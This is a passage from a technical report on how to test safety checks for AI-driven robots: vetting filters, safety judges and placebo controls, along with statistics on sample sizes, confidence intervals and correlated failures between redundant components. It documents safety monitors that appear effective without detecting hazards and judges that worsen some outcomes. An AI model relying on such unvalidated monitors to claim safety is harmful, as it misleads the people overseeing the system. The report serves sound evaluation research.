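Jin and colleagues got better results with a narrower question. They identified the visible detail that would decide between two possible answers, then asked the model about it without revealing either answer. This overturned 24% of the wrong acceptances and 12% of the right ones. In the kitchen counter example, the question might be "Does the object beside the sponge end in a blade or a bowl?" That seems more useful than asking whether "pick spoon" is safe, because answering it requires checking the feature that separates a knife from a spoon.

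The 71% figure probably overstates the problem for a household robot. The experiment used six small open models, and in a separate comparison, models accepted wrong answers 22 to 34 percentage points more often on medical images than on general ones. The experiment supports the need to test image access more strongly than it supports any estimate of how often a modern vetting model would fail in a kitchen.

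### Testing whether a safety score responds to hazards

An image-based safety check can improve a robot's record without detecting hazards. In *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard* (October 2026), Tetteh and Fleming reported a placebo test of a safety score for simulated vehicles. The score came from CLIP, an older vision-language model that measures how well an image matches a caption. CLIP compared each camera frame with four captions about safe driving and four about danger, such as "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier".

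On a simulated racetrack, the score began to fall about twenty steps before the car hit something. Tetteh and Fleming compared the moments before collisions with placebo moments, which came from the same drives but were not followed by a collision. The score was lower before a collision even when the nearest obstacles were at similar distances and angles. Taken alone, this would suggest that the score detected the approaching hazard.

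Other controls suggest instead that the score measured how closely a frame resembled a racecar on a track. A car that has drifted off line may stop matching that description before it hits anything. The fall was largest when the nearest obstacle was far away (1.37 standard deviations) and much smaller when it was close (0.34, with a confidence interval that included zero), though Tetteh and Fleming didn't formally test that difference. Rewriting the four safe captions as negative statements hardly changed the result, while captions about unrelated scenes reversed it.

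Finally, Tetteh and Fleming tested whether the score's contents mattered in training. They trained simulated cars in a second driving environment and used the score to adjust the size of a reward bonus.

| Score used in training | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|
| None | 28.1% |
| Actual score | 19.2% |
| The same constant value at every step | 17.6% |
| Scores replayed from a different drive | 21.0% |

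Cars trained with a constant in place of the actual score did about as well as those trained with the score, even though a constant can't respond to a hazard. Ten to 15 training runs per condition are too few to prove that the two are equally good, but the result does show that a safer policy isn't evidence that the score detects danger.

CLIP is much weaker than current vetting models, so the result is little evidence of how well they perceive hazards. The controls are still easy to reuse. For a vetting filter, the equivalent of a constant score is to reject the same share of tasks at random. AutoRT's constitutional filter rejected 20 of the 50 tasks from the constitutional prompt. Random rejection would have caught 6 of the 15 unsafe tasks on average, and the filter caught 10 (own calculation). Its advantage over random rejection is smaller than its 67% recall might suggest, because it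 also rejected 10 of the 35 safe tasks.

For vetting from images, a safe twin can serve as the control, in this case a picture of the same counter without the hazard.

In the same study, Tetteh and Fleming recorded the same moments from four simulated viewpoints. On the racetrack, the score fell before collisions only in the view from the car. In another environment, it fell only in the two overhead views, and in a third, it fell in three of the four views. A second camera may therefore add nothing, or may provide the only useful view, so a developer has to test it in the robot's own surroundings.

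Adding a second camera to the robot gives the vetting stage both a new image and a new angle. Taking another picture with the first camera controls for the extra image. If that picture prevents as many misses as the second camera does, the benefit comes from the extra image and not from the new angle.

### Adding a safety judge

Adding a stage can also make a pipeline worse. In SafetyALFRED, Torres-Fonseca and colleagues added a safety judge, a second copy of the planner's model that looked for hazards first. The planner then received the judge's written answer along with the image and the ground-truth text. Average mitigation rose for eight of the nine open models they tested and fell slightly for the other. Results for Qwen 3 VL 32B varied widely by hazard.

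| Hazard | Judge recognised | Planner alone mitigated | Planner with judge mitigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metal or flammable object in a microwave | 75.7% | 0.7% | 71.1% |
| Water-sensitive object in a sink | 60.4% | 1.9% | 49.1% |
| Open cabinet | 16.0% | 4.7% | 8.0% |
| Open refrigerator | 9.5% | 15.1% | 15.1% |
| Object on a dirty floor | 82.4% | 24.3% | 8.1% |
| Burner left on | 99.5% | 71.2% | 43.7% |

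The judge greatly improved results for microwaves and sinks, where the planner alone had done almost nothing, but worsened them for burners and dirty floors. All four changes were statistically significant, and they partly cancel in the overall average, which rose from 19.7% to 32.5%.

The judge recognised nearly all of the burners, so failure to notice them can't explain the loss. In at least 56% of the burner cases, the judge named the hazard and the planner still didn't turn the burner off (own calculation from the published rates). With the ground-truth text, this model also reported hazards in 57% of moments that had none, and these false alarms may have contributed to the loss by distracting the planner.

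Unlike a vetting stage, this judge advises the planner and can't block anything. A filter that only rejects tasks can replace a safe proposal with an unsafe one only if the pipeline generates new proposals after a rejection. An adviser can make the plan safer or less safe, so its effect has to be measured separately for each kind of hazard.

Torres-Fonseca and colleagues suggest that a separate judge helps because a planner attends less to hazards while working on its task. Their comparison can't isolate that effect, because adding the judge also adds text to the planner's prompt. A replayed answer could serve as a control here too, with the planner receiving a judge's answer of similar length from a different kitchen. If the planner left as many burners on as it did with the answer for its own kitchen, the extra text would be the likely cause of the improvement.

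## How many scenes a claim of redundancy needs

Most of the published samples described so far are small. AutoRT's vetting sample had 31 unsuitable tasks, and its prompt test had about 50 proposals per prompt. Vetting's miss rate after a misperception matters most for redundancy, but it usually has the smallest sample, because a scene counts towards it only if perception and the proposal stage both failed in that scene.

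### Only earlier failures count

In the 1,000-scene example, perception misdescribes 100 scenes, 30 of them lead to an unsafe proposal, and vetting misses 18 of the 30. The 60% miss rate therefore has a sample size of 30, and its 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true rates that fit the data, runs from 41% to 77%. Dividing the 18 misses by all 1,000 scenes gives a much narrower interval, 1.1% to 2.8%, but for how often all three stages fail, which is of little use for judging how well vetting protects the robot once perception is wrong.

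Narrowing the interval for the 60% rate to about 10 percentage points either way takes roughly 100 unsafe proposals that follow misperceptions, or about 3,300 scenes. Better perception increases the number of scenes needed. If a new caption model misdescribes 10 scenes in 1,000 instead of 100, a 1,000-scene log will contain only about three such proposals instead of 30.

A vetting miss rate should be calculated over unsafe proposals only, because a safe proposal cannot be wrongly accepted. *Bounded Loops* (2026) tested checks on the work of AI agents and found that none of 209 defective cases got through, which puts the false acceptance rate below 1.8%. An earlier version reported 1.4% because it had divided by all 271 cases, including 62 that were sound.

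### Exact intervals and the rule of three

Suppose vetting misses k of n unsafe proposals. The *Clopper–Pearson interval*, also called the exact interval, has these limits:

P(k or more misses | true rate = lower limit) = 0.025

P(k or fewer misses | true rate = upper limit) = 0.025

Both probabilities come from the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each number of misses in n independent proposals. For AutoRT's 14 misses in 31, the interval for the miss rate is 27% to 64% (own calculation), so vetting may have caught anywhere from 36% to 73% of unsuitable tasks.

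The more familiar method, adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors, relies on a bell-curve approximation that fails in small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested it on simulated data in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, and its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 cases. With no misses, its interval shrinks to a single point at zero. They prefer the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one to the exact interval, which is usually wider than necessary. The choice makes little difference for AutoRT, where the Wilson interval is 29% to 62% (own calculation), and for a safety claim an interval that is too wide is better than one that is too narrow.

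A draft on benchmark testing from NIST, the US standards institute, also asks evaluators to report confidence intervals or standard errors and to qualify their claims, according to the trade publication Executive Gov. NIST announced the draft in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and sought comments until March 2026.

With no misses, the calculation is simple enough to do by hand. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of n proposals without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a one-sided 95% upper limit:

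p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation is called the *rule of three*. If there are no misses in 30 unsafe proposals, the miss rate could still be as high as about 10%. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a protocol for evaluating AI systems, similarly reports an upper limit of 13.9% on the false admission rate after finding no false admissions among 20 components.

AutoRT's prompt test had 5 accepted unsafe tasks in 50, which gives an interval of about 3% to 22%. That interval includes the 4.4% predicted under independence but also rates more than four times as high, so this comparison alone can neither reject independence nor support it.

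The prediction is also uncertain, because it is the product of two uncertain rates, 15/50 (interval 18% to 45%) and 6/41 (about 6% to 29%). The product could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 13%. Even if 4.4% were exactly right for independent stages and the true rate were 10%, a test of 50 independent proposals would find a significant excess only 38% of the time (own calculations).

### Planning for a 1% miss rate

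To claim with 95% confidence that vetting misses under 1% of unsafe proposals, a developer needs to test it on about 300 unsafe proposals and find no misses, because 299 is the smallest n for which 0.99ⁿ is at most 0.05. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the same number for safety tests of language models.

In AutoRT's sample, 12% of proposals were unsuitable. At that rate, finding 299 unsafe proposals requires labelling about 2,500 proposals. If the claim concerns only unsafe proposals due to misperception, and these are a fifth of all unsafe proposals, finding 299 of them requires labelling about 12,500.

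| Claimed miss rate (95% confidence) | Unsafe proposals, no miss | Unsafe proposals, one miss | Labelled proposals, no miss | Labelled proposals if only a fifth of unsafe ones count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 29 | 46 | 240 | 1,200 |
| Under 5% | 59 | 93 | 490 | 2,500 |
| Under 1% | 299 | 473 | 2,500 | 12,500 |
| Under 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 | 25,000 | 125,000 |

The last two columns are this report's own calculations, rounded, and they are optimistic. AutoRT's 12% includes infeasible but harmless tasks, so unsafe tasks were probably rarer.

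The plan should also allow for some misses. A vetting stage with a true miss rate of 0.5% satisfies the claim, but it has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 unsafe proposals without a miss. An 80% chance would require a true miss rate of about 0.07%. The developer could instead decide in advance to accept up to two misses in 628 unsafe proposals. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for certifying learned controllers, notes that the required number of tests grows rapidly as the observed failure rate approaches the limit.

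It's important to fix the number of scenes before labelling starts. Someone who keeps labelling until the result looks good will eventually get a good result by luck, and an ordinary confidence interval doesn't account for that. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of research on robot hands, recommends that anyone who wants to stop early use a sequential test and report an interval designed for repeated checking.

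These numbers far exceed what robot studies usually collect. Among the surveyed papers that stated how many real trials they ran per task or condition, the most common number was ten. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark, notes that ten trials leave an uncertainty of about ±30 percentage points when the success rate is near 50%. It recommends at least 100 trials per task for conclusions about single tasks.

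A developer can test vetting without moving a robot arm by running thousands of stored proposals through the model overnight, so most of the work is in labelling. Fault injection reduces that work. In the earlier example, 200 altered descriptions led to 60 unsafe proposals, so about 1,000 would supply the 300 needed. However, the resulting claim would cover only the injected kinds of error, and real errors may be harder to catch.

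### Why "no significant correlation" shows little

A developer might instead test whether perception errors and vetting misses are correlated, find no significant correlation, and conclude that the stages fail independently. But a small sample will often miss a strong dependence. *Power* is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size. For a correlation ρ in n independent cases, it is approximately

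power ≈ Φ( √(n − 3) · artanh(ρ) − 1.96 )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and artanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent, which makes the spread of sample correlations roughly the same for any ρ.

Take 31 unsafe proposals, as in AutoRT's sample, and suppose that a third follow a wrong description and that vetting misses 45% overall.

| True ρ | Miss rate after a wrong description | Miss rate after a right one | Power with 31 proposals | Proposals for 80% power |
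|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 41% | 8% | 783 |
| 0.2 | 59% | 38% | 19% | 194 |
| 0.3 | 66% | 34% | 37% | 85 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 27% | 83% | about 30 |

In the third row, vetting misses almost twice as often when the description is wrong, but the test would still fail to detect this difference 63% of the time.

This problem affects published work on AI safety. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety benchmarks for AI agents, reports that one of its comparisons, which covered 18 models, had only about 35% power to detect a correlation of 0.4. The smallest correlation it could detect with 80% power was 0.62.

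Significant results from small samples are also unreliable because they tend to exaggerate the true effect (*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, 2026). With 31 proposals, a sample correlation has to reach about 0.35 to be significant. If the true correlation is 0.2, every significant positive result will overstate it by at least 75%.

To support a claim of near-independence, the developer has to state beforehand how much dependence would be tolerable, then show that the whole confidence interval lies within that limit. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* applied this rule to one of its own results and did not call two effects equivalent, because the interval extended beyond the range fixed in advance. A claim about protection is simpler to support with an upper bound on the miss rate after a misperception, without estimating the correlation.

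### Several proposals from one scene

All the calculations above assume that proposals are independent, but one wrong caption can lead to several unsafe proposals. As an extreme case, suppose AutoRT's 31 unsuitable tasks came from eight scenes, and vetting missed either all or none of the tasks in each. That would leave only eight independent results. If vetting failed in four scenes, the interval would be 16% to 84% instead of 27% to 64%.

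Kaur uses a standard correction, the *design effect*. For clusters of average size m,

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) · r)

where r measures how similar the results within a cluster are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With 300 unsafe proposals, five per scene and an r of 0.3, the effective sample size is 136. If vetting misses none, the upper limit on its miss rate is then about 2.2%, more than double the 1% that the full count suggests. Kaur describes the correction as a rough guide and recommends a statistical model of the clusters for the final bound.

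Another method, the *cluster bootstrap*, resamples whole scenes. For AutoRT's sample, a program would draw 64 scenes at random from the 64 in the log, allowing repeats, and keep every proposal from each scene it draws. It would calculate the miss rate, repeat this several thousand times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. The method keeps related proposals together, but it is unreliable if only a few scenes contain unsafe proposals, and it fails if there were no misses, because every resample would have none either. In those cases, the developer can count scenes instead. If vetting accepts nothing unsafe in 299 scenes that each had at least one unsafe proposal, then with 95% confidence it lets something unsafe through in fewer than 1% of such scenes.

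The choice of unit can determine whether a test reaches a verdict. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, tested whether a detector that finds cars in laser scans keeps its share of false detections under a limit when conditions change. When they counted each frame as independent, they reached a verdict in 168 of 240 comparisons. But neighbouring frames show nearly the same scene, and when they counted each continuous recording as one unit, they reached a verdict in only 5. Testing a limit of 1% requires at least 299 recordings, and the validation sets of the two datasets had 150 and 45.

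For robots that work through a series of jobs, *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for industrial robots, recommends treating a whole run as one unit, because each job depends on the state that earlier jobs left behind. It adds that statistical corrections for clustering can be unreliable when there are few runs.

The unit to count depends on the claim. A developer who photographs one knife in 300 scenes learns a lot about that knife but little about knives in general. For claims about unfamiliar objects, *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* counts objects instead of trials, and estimates that an uncertainty of 10 percentage points requires 93 objects.

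With enough data, a *mixed model* can separate the difficulty of each scene from chance variation. In a NIST report, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) recommend mixed models for AI benchmarks, partly because the models estimate how difficult each test item is. Estimates from a robot log would also help show whether perception and vetting have trouble with the same scenes.

### Comparing two vetting stages on the same proposals

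When two versions of vetting are run on the same stored proposals, the cases where they agree don't show which is better, so *McNemar's test* uses only the disagreements. If the versions are equally good, each disagreement is equally likely to favour either one.

In the earlier table of replacements, 30 unsafe proposals followed a wrong caption. The original vetting model missed 18 of them when it read the caption and 11 when it read the image. Suppose the image version caught eight that the caption version missed, and missed one that the caption version caught. If each version were equally likely to be right when they disagreed, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time (p = 0.039). A test that ignored the pairing and compared 18 of 30 with 11 of 30 would give p ≈ 0.12, so the result is significant only if the test uses the pairing. Several disagreements from the same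 scene should count as one.

Pairing also reduces the sample needed. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, estimates that distinguishing success rates of 60% and 70% takes about 356 independent trials per policy. For a 20-point gap, which is easier to detect, *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* estimates 57 matched pairs if the two policies disagree on 30% of trials. Two separate samples would need about 93 trials each to distinguish 50% from 70% (own calculation).

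Comparing two low miss rates takes many more test cases than setting an upper limit on one. Kaur estimates that when one model has a harm rate of 1%, showing that another has half that rate takes about 3,700 test cases per model. This is more than twelve times the 299 needed to set an upper limit from a test with no failures.

### Deliberately hard test sets

Unsafe proposals are rare in ordinary scenes, so a developer may fill the test set with clutter, glare and sharp objects. This supplies more failures to study, but the overall miss rate then describes the test set and not the robot's normal work. If the share of each kind of case in normal work is known, the developer can correct the estimate by reweighting:

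deployment miss rate = Σ (share of such cases in deployment × miss rate in the test)

Suppose the test contains 100 unsafe proposals that follow misperceptions, 80 from hard scenes and 20 from easy ones. Vetting misses 40 of the 80 and 2 of the 20, or 42% overall. If 60% of such proposals in deployment come from easy scenes, the reweighted miss rate is 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 50% = 26%. The weights must be shares of unsafe proposals after misperceptions, not shares of scenes, or the estimate will contain the averaging mistake that Popov and Strigini warned about.

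Reweighting doesn't recover the information lost by testing few easy cases. In this example, the 20 easy proposals account for about three quarters of the variance in the estimate. The 26% estimate has a standard error of 4.6 percentage points, slightly more than if all 100 proposals had come from ordinary use.

If the mix of conditions in deployment is unknown, the developer can test each condition separately. Patel and Jung point out that a detector whose error rate is below a limit in every condition will also be below it for any mix of them, as long as the test cases for each condition resemble those in operation. For a 1% limit, this takes at least 299 cases without a failure in each condition. A hard test set is sensible here because rare conditions would otherwise have too few cases.

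No weighting can correct for a condition that the test leaves out. Kaur argues that a system could behave perfectly on every kind of case in the test and still fail on most cases in use, so a clean result is not evidence about deployment without some reason to think the test cases resemble those in use. Kaur also warns that adaptive testing can inflate the number of trials. If a tester tries a hundred wordings of a dangerous task, basing each on the last response, they should count as one trial.

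### The redundancy argument from automated driving

Developers of self-driving cars face a much worse sample-size problem. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) aimed for one fatality per billion hours of driving, a rate that would take on the order of a billion hours of data to verify directly. They argued that a design with independent sensing subsystems could be validated with about 100,000 hours.

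Weast (2020), in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, calculates how often a camera-only subsystem and a subsystem using radar and laser scanners would fail together. If each has a dangerous failure once in 10,000 hours and they fail independently, they fail together once in 100 million hours. A fleet of 100 vehicles could demonstrate the rate for each subsystem in a few months.

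The multiplication is sensitive to even a slight correlation. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, simplify the earlier formula for joint failures to the case of two subsystems with the same small failure rate p:

joint failure rate ≈ ρp + p²

Unless ρ is about as small as p, the first term dominates. For Weast's subsystems, the formula gives these results (own calculations).

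| Correlation ρ | Both subsystems fail once in |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 million hours |
| 0.01 | 1 million hours |
| 0.25 | 40,000 hours |
| 0.6 | 17,000 hours |

At a correlation of 0.6, the second subsystem hardly helps.

Gottschalk and colleagues then measured error correlations between small neural networks on simple image tasks. Pairs with the same training data, architecture and method of setting initial weights had correlations of 0.71 on handwritten letters and 0.73 on small photographs. Pairs that differed in all three had correlations of 0.58 and 0.65. Separate training data accounted for almost all of the reduction, and changing the architecture had very little effect.

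They also trained five networks on views of three-dimensional digits from different angles, somewhat like giving each its own camera. The average correlation was about 0.25. Training networks to avoid each other's errors also lowered the correlation, but strong versions of this made them much less accurate, with average accuracy falling from 91% to 72% in one experiment.

These are toy problems, with average error rates from about 9% to 34% in the letter and photograph tests. Gottschalk and colleagues say that the results don't apply directly to cameras, radar and laser scanners, which differ physically much more than two views of a digit do. The value of 0.6 is therefore not an estimate for a car or a household robot. But Weast's calculation needs a correlation of around 0.0001, and even the most diverse networks had correlations thousands of times higher. Newer models also show little sign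 of making increasingly different mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that language models' errors become more similar as the models become more capable.

A developer could try to prove that the correlation is low enough. Gottschalk and colleagues calculated how much data that takes in the best case, where the true correlation is exactly zero. Let p_tol be the highest tolerable joint failure rate. Each subsystem may then fail at a rate of √p_tol, and the correlation has to be no larger than that. With N cases, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation extends about 1.96/√N either way, so

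1.96/√N ≤ √p_tol, which gives N ≥ 3.84/p_tol

The printed value of 2.71, used in place of 3.84, is for a 90% interval. Testing the complete system directly takes about 3/p_tol cases if no joint failures occur. Proving independence therefore needs at least as much data as the direct test it was supposed to replace.

For driving, direct evidence is estimated to take at least 1.5 trillion labelled video frames. Two independent subsystems would reduce that to 52 million, but a correlation of just 0.01 between them would raise it to 37 billion. The numbers are smaller for a robot with a tolerable joint failure rate of 1%. Showing that the correlation is below 0.1 takes about 384 cases, while showing directly that the joint rate is below 1% takes 299 and requires no assumption about correlation.

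### Bounds from variation in difficulty

In the Eckhardt–Lee model, the excess of joint failures depends on how much difficulty varies between scenes, so even partial knowledge of difficulty can be used to bound the joint failure rate. *Estimating worst case failure dependency with partial knowledge of the difficulty function* (Bishop and Strigini, 2014) derives such bounds for two models drawn from the same population. Let p be the average failure rate of one model, θ_high its failure probability in the hardest kind of scene, and θ_low its failure probability in the easiest.

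- If only θ_high is known, the joint rate is at most θ_high · p.
- If only the ratio k = θ_high/θ_low is known, the joint rate is at most p² · (k + 1)²/(4k), provided p is no more than 2/(k + 1).
- If both are known, the joint rate is at most (θ_high + θ_low) · p − θ_high · θ_low.

In the earlier example with easy and hard scenes, models failed 1% of the time in easy scenes, 30% in hard ones and 3.9% overall. The three bounds are 1.17%, 1.22% and 0.91%. The last equals the actual joint rate because the worst case contains only the easiest and hardest scenes, as this example does. All three are much tighter than the Fréchet bound of 3.9%.

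The ratio can be small in practice. Bishop and Strigini used failure data from about 3,000 programs written for one mathematical problem, where the hardest inputs caused failures 2.25 times as often as the easiest. With that ratio, the joint failure rate could be at most about 17% above the rate for independent failures. But if models almost never fail on some scenes, which could include a bare, well-lit table, k is enormous and the second bound is useless. Bishop and Strigini also say there is no credible way yet to predict difficulty for a specific safety application.

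A different bound works when the developer knows how one component performs in each kind of scene but has only an overall failure rate for the other. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2004) developed it in *The impact of 'difficulty' variation on the probability of coincident failure* for a nuclear reactor's protection system, where engineers could estimate a hardware failure rate for each type of emergency but only an average rate for software. They assume the worst case by assigning the software's failures to the type of emergency where the other channel's hardware is most likely to fail. Once the software is assumed to fail in every emergency of that type, they assign the remaining failures to the type where the hardware is next most likely to fail, and so on.

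Suppose a robot's perception fails in 30% of hard scenes and 1% of easy ones, and a tenth of scenes are hard. A separate safety model with its own camera misses hazards in 5% of scenes. If the two components fail independently within each difficulty level, the worst case is that all of the safety model's failures happen in hard scenes, and both components fail in 5% × 30% = 1.5% of scenes. If their failures were independent across all scenes, the joint rate would be 0.2%. The Fréchet upper bound is 3.9%.

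All of these bounds assume that, within one kind of scene, a failure of one component doesn't make a failure of the other more likely. That may be roughly true of a safety model with its own camera if the categories are narrow enough, but it isn't true of a vetting stage that reads the caption. For that design, knowing how difficulty varies doesn't help, and without a count of joint failures the developer can use only the Fréchet bound.
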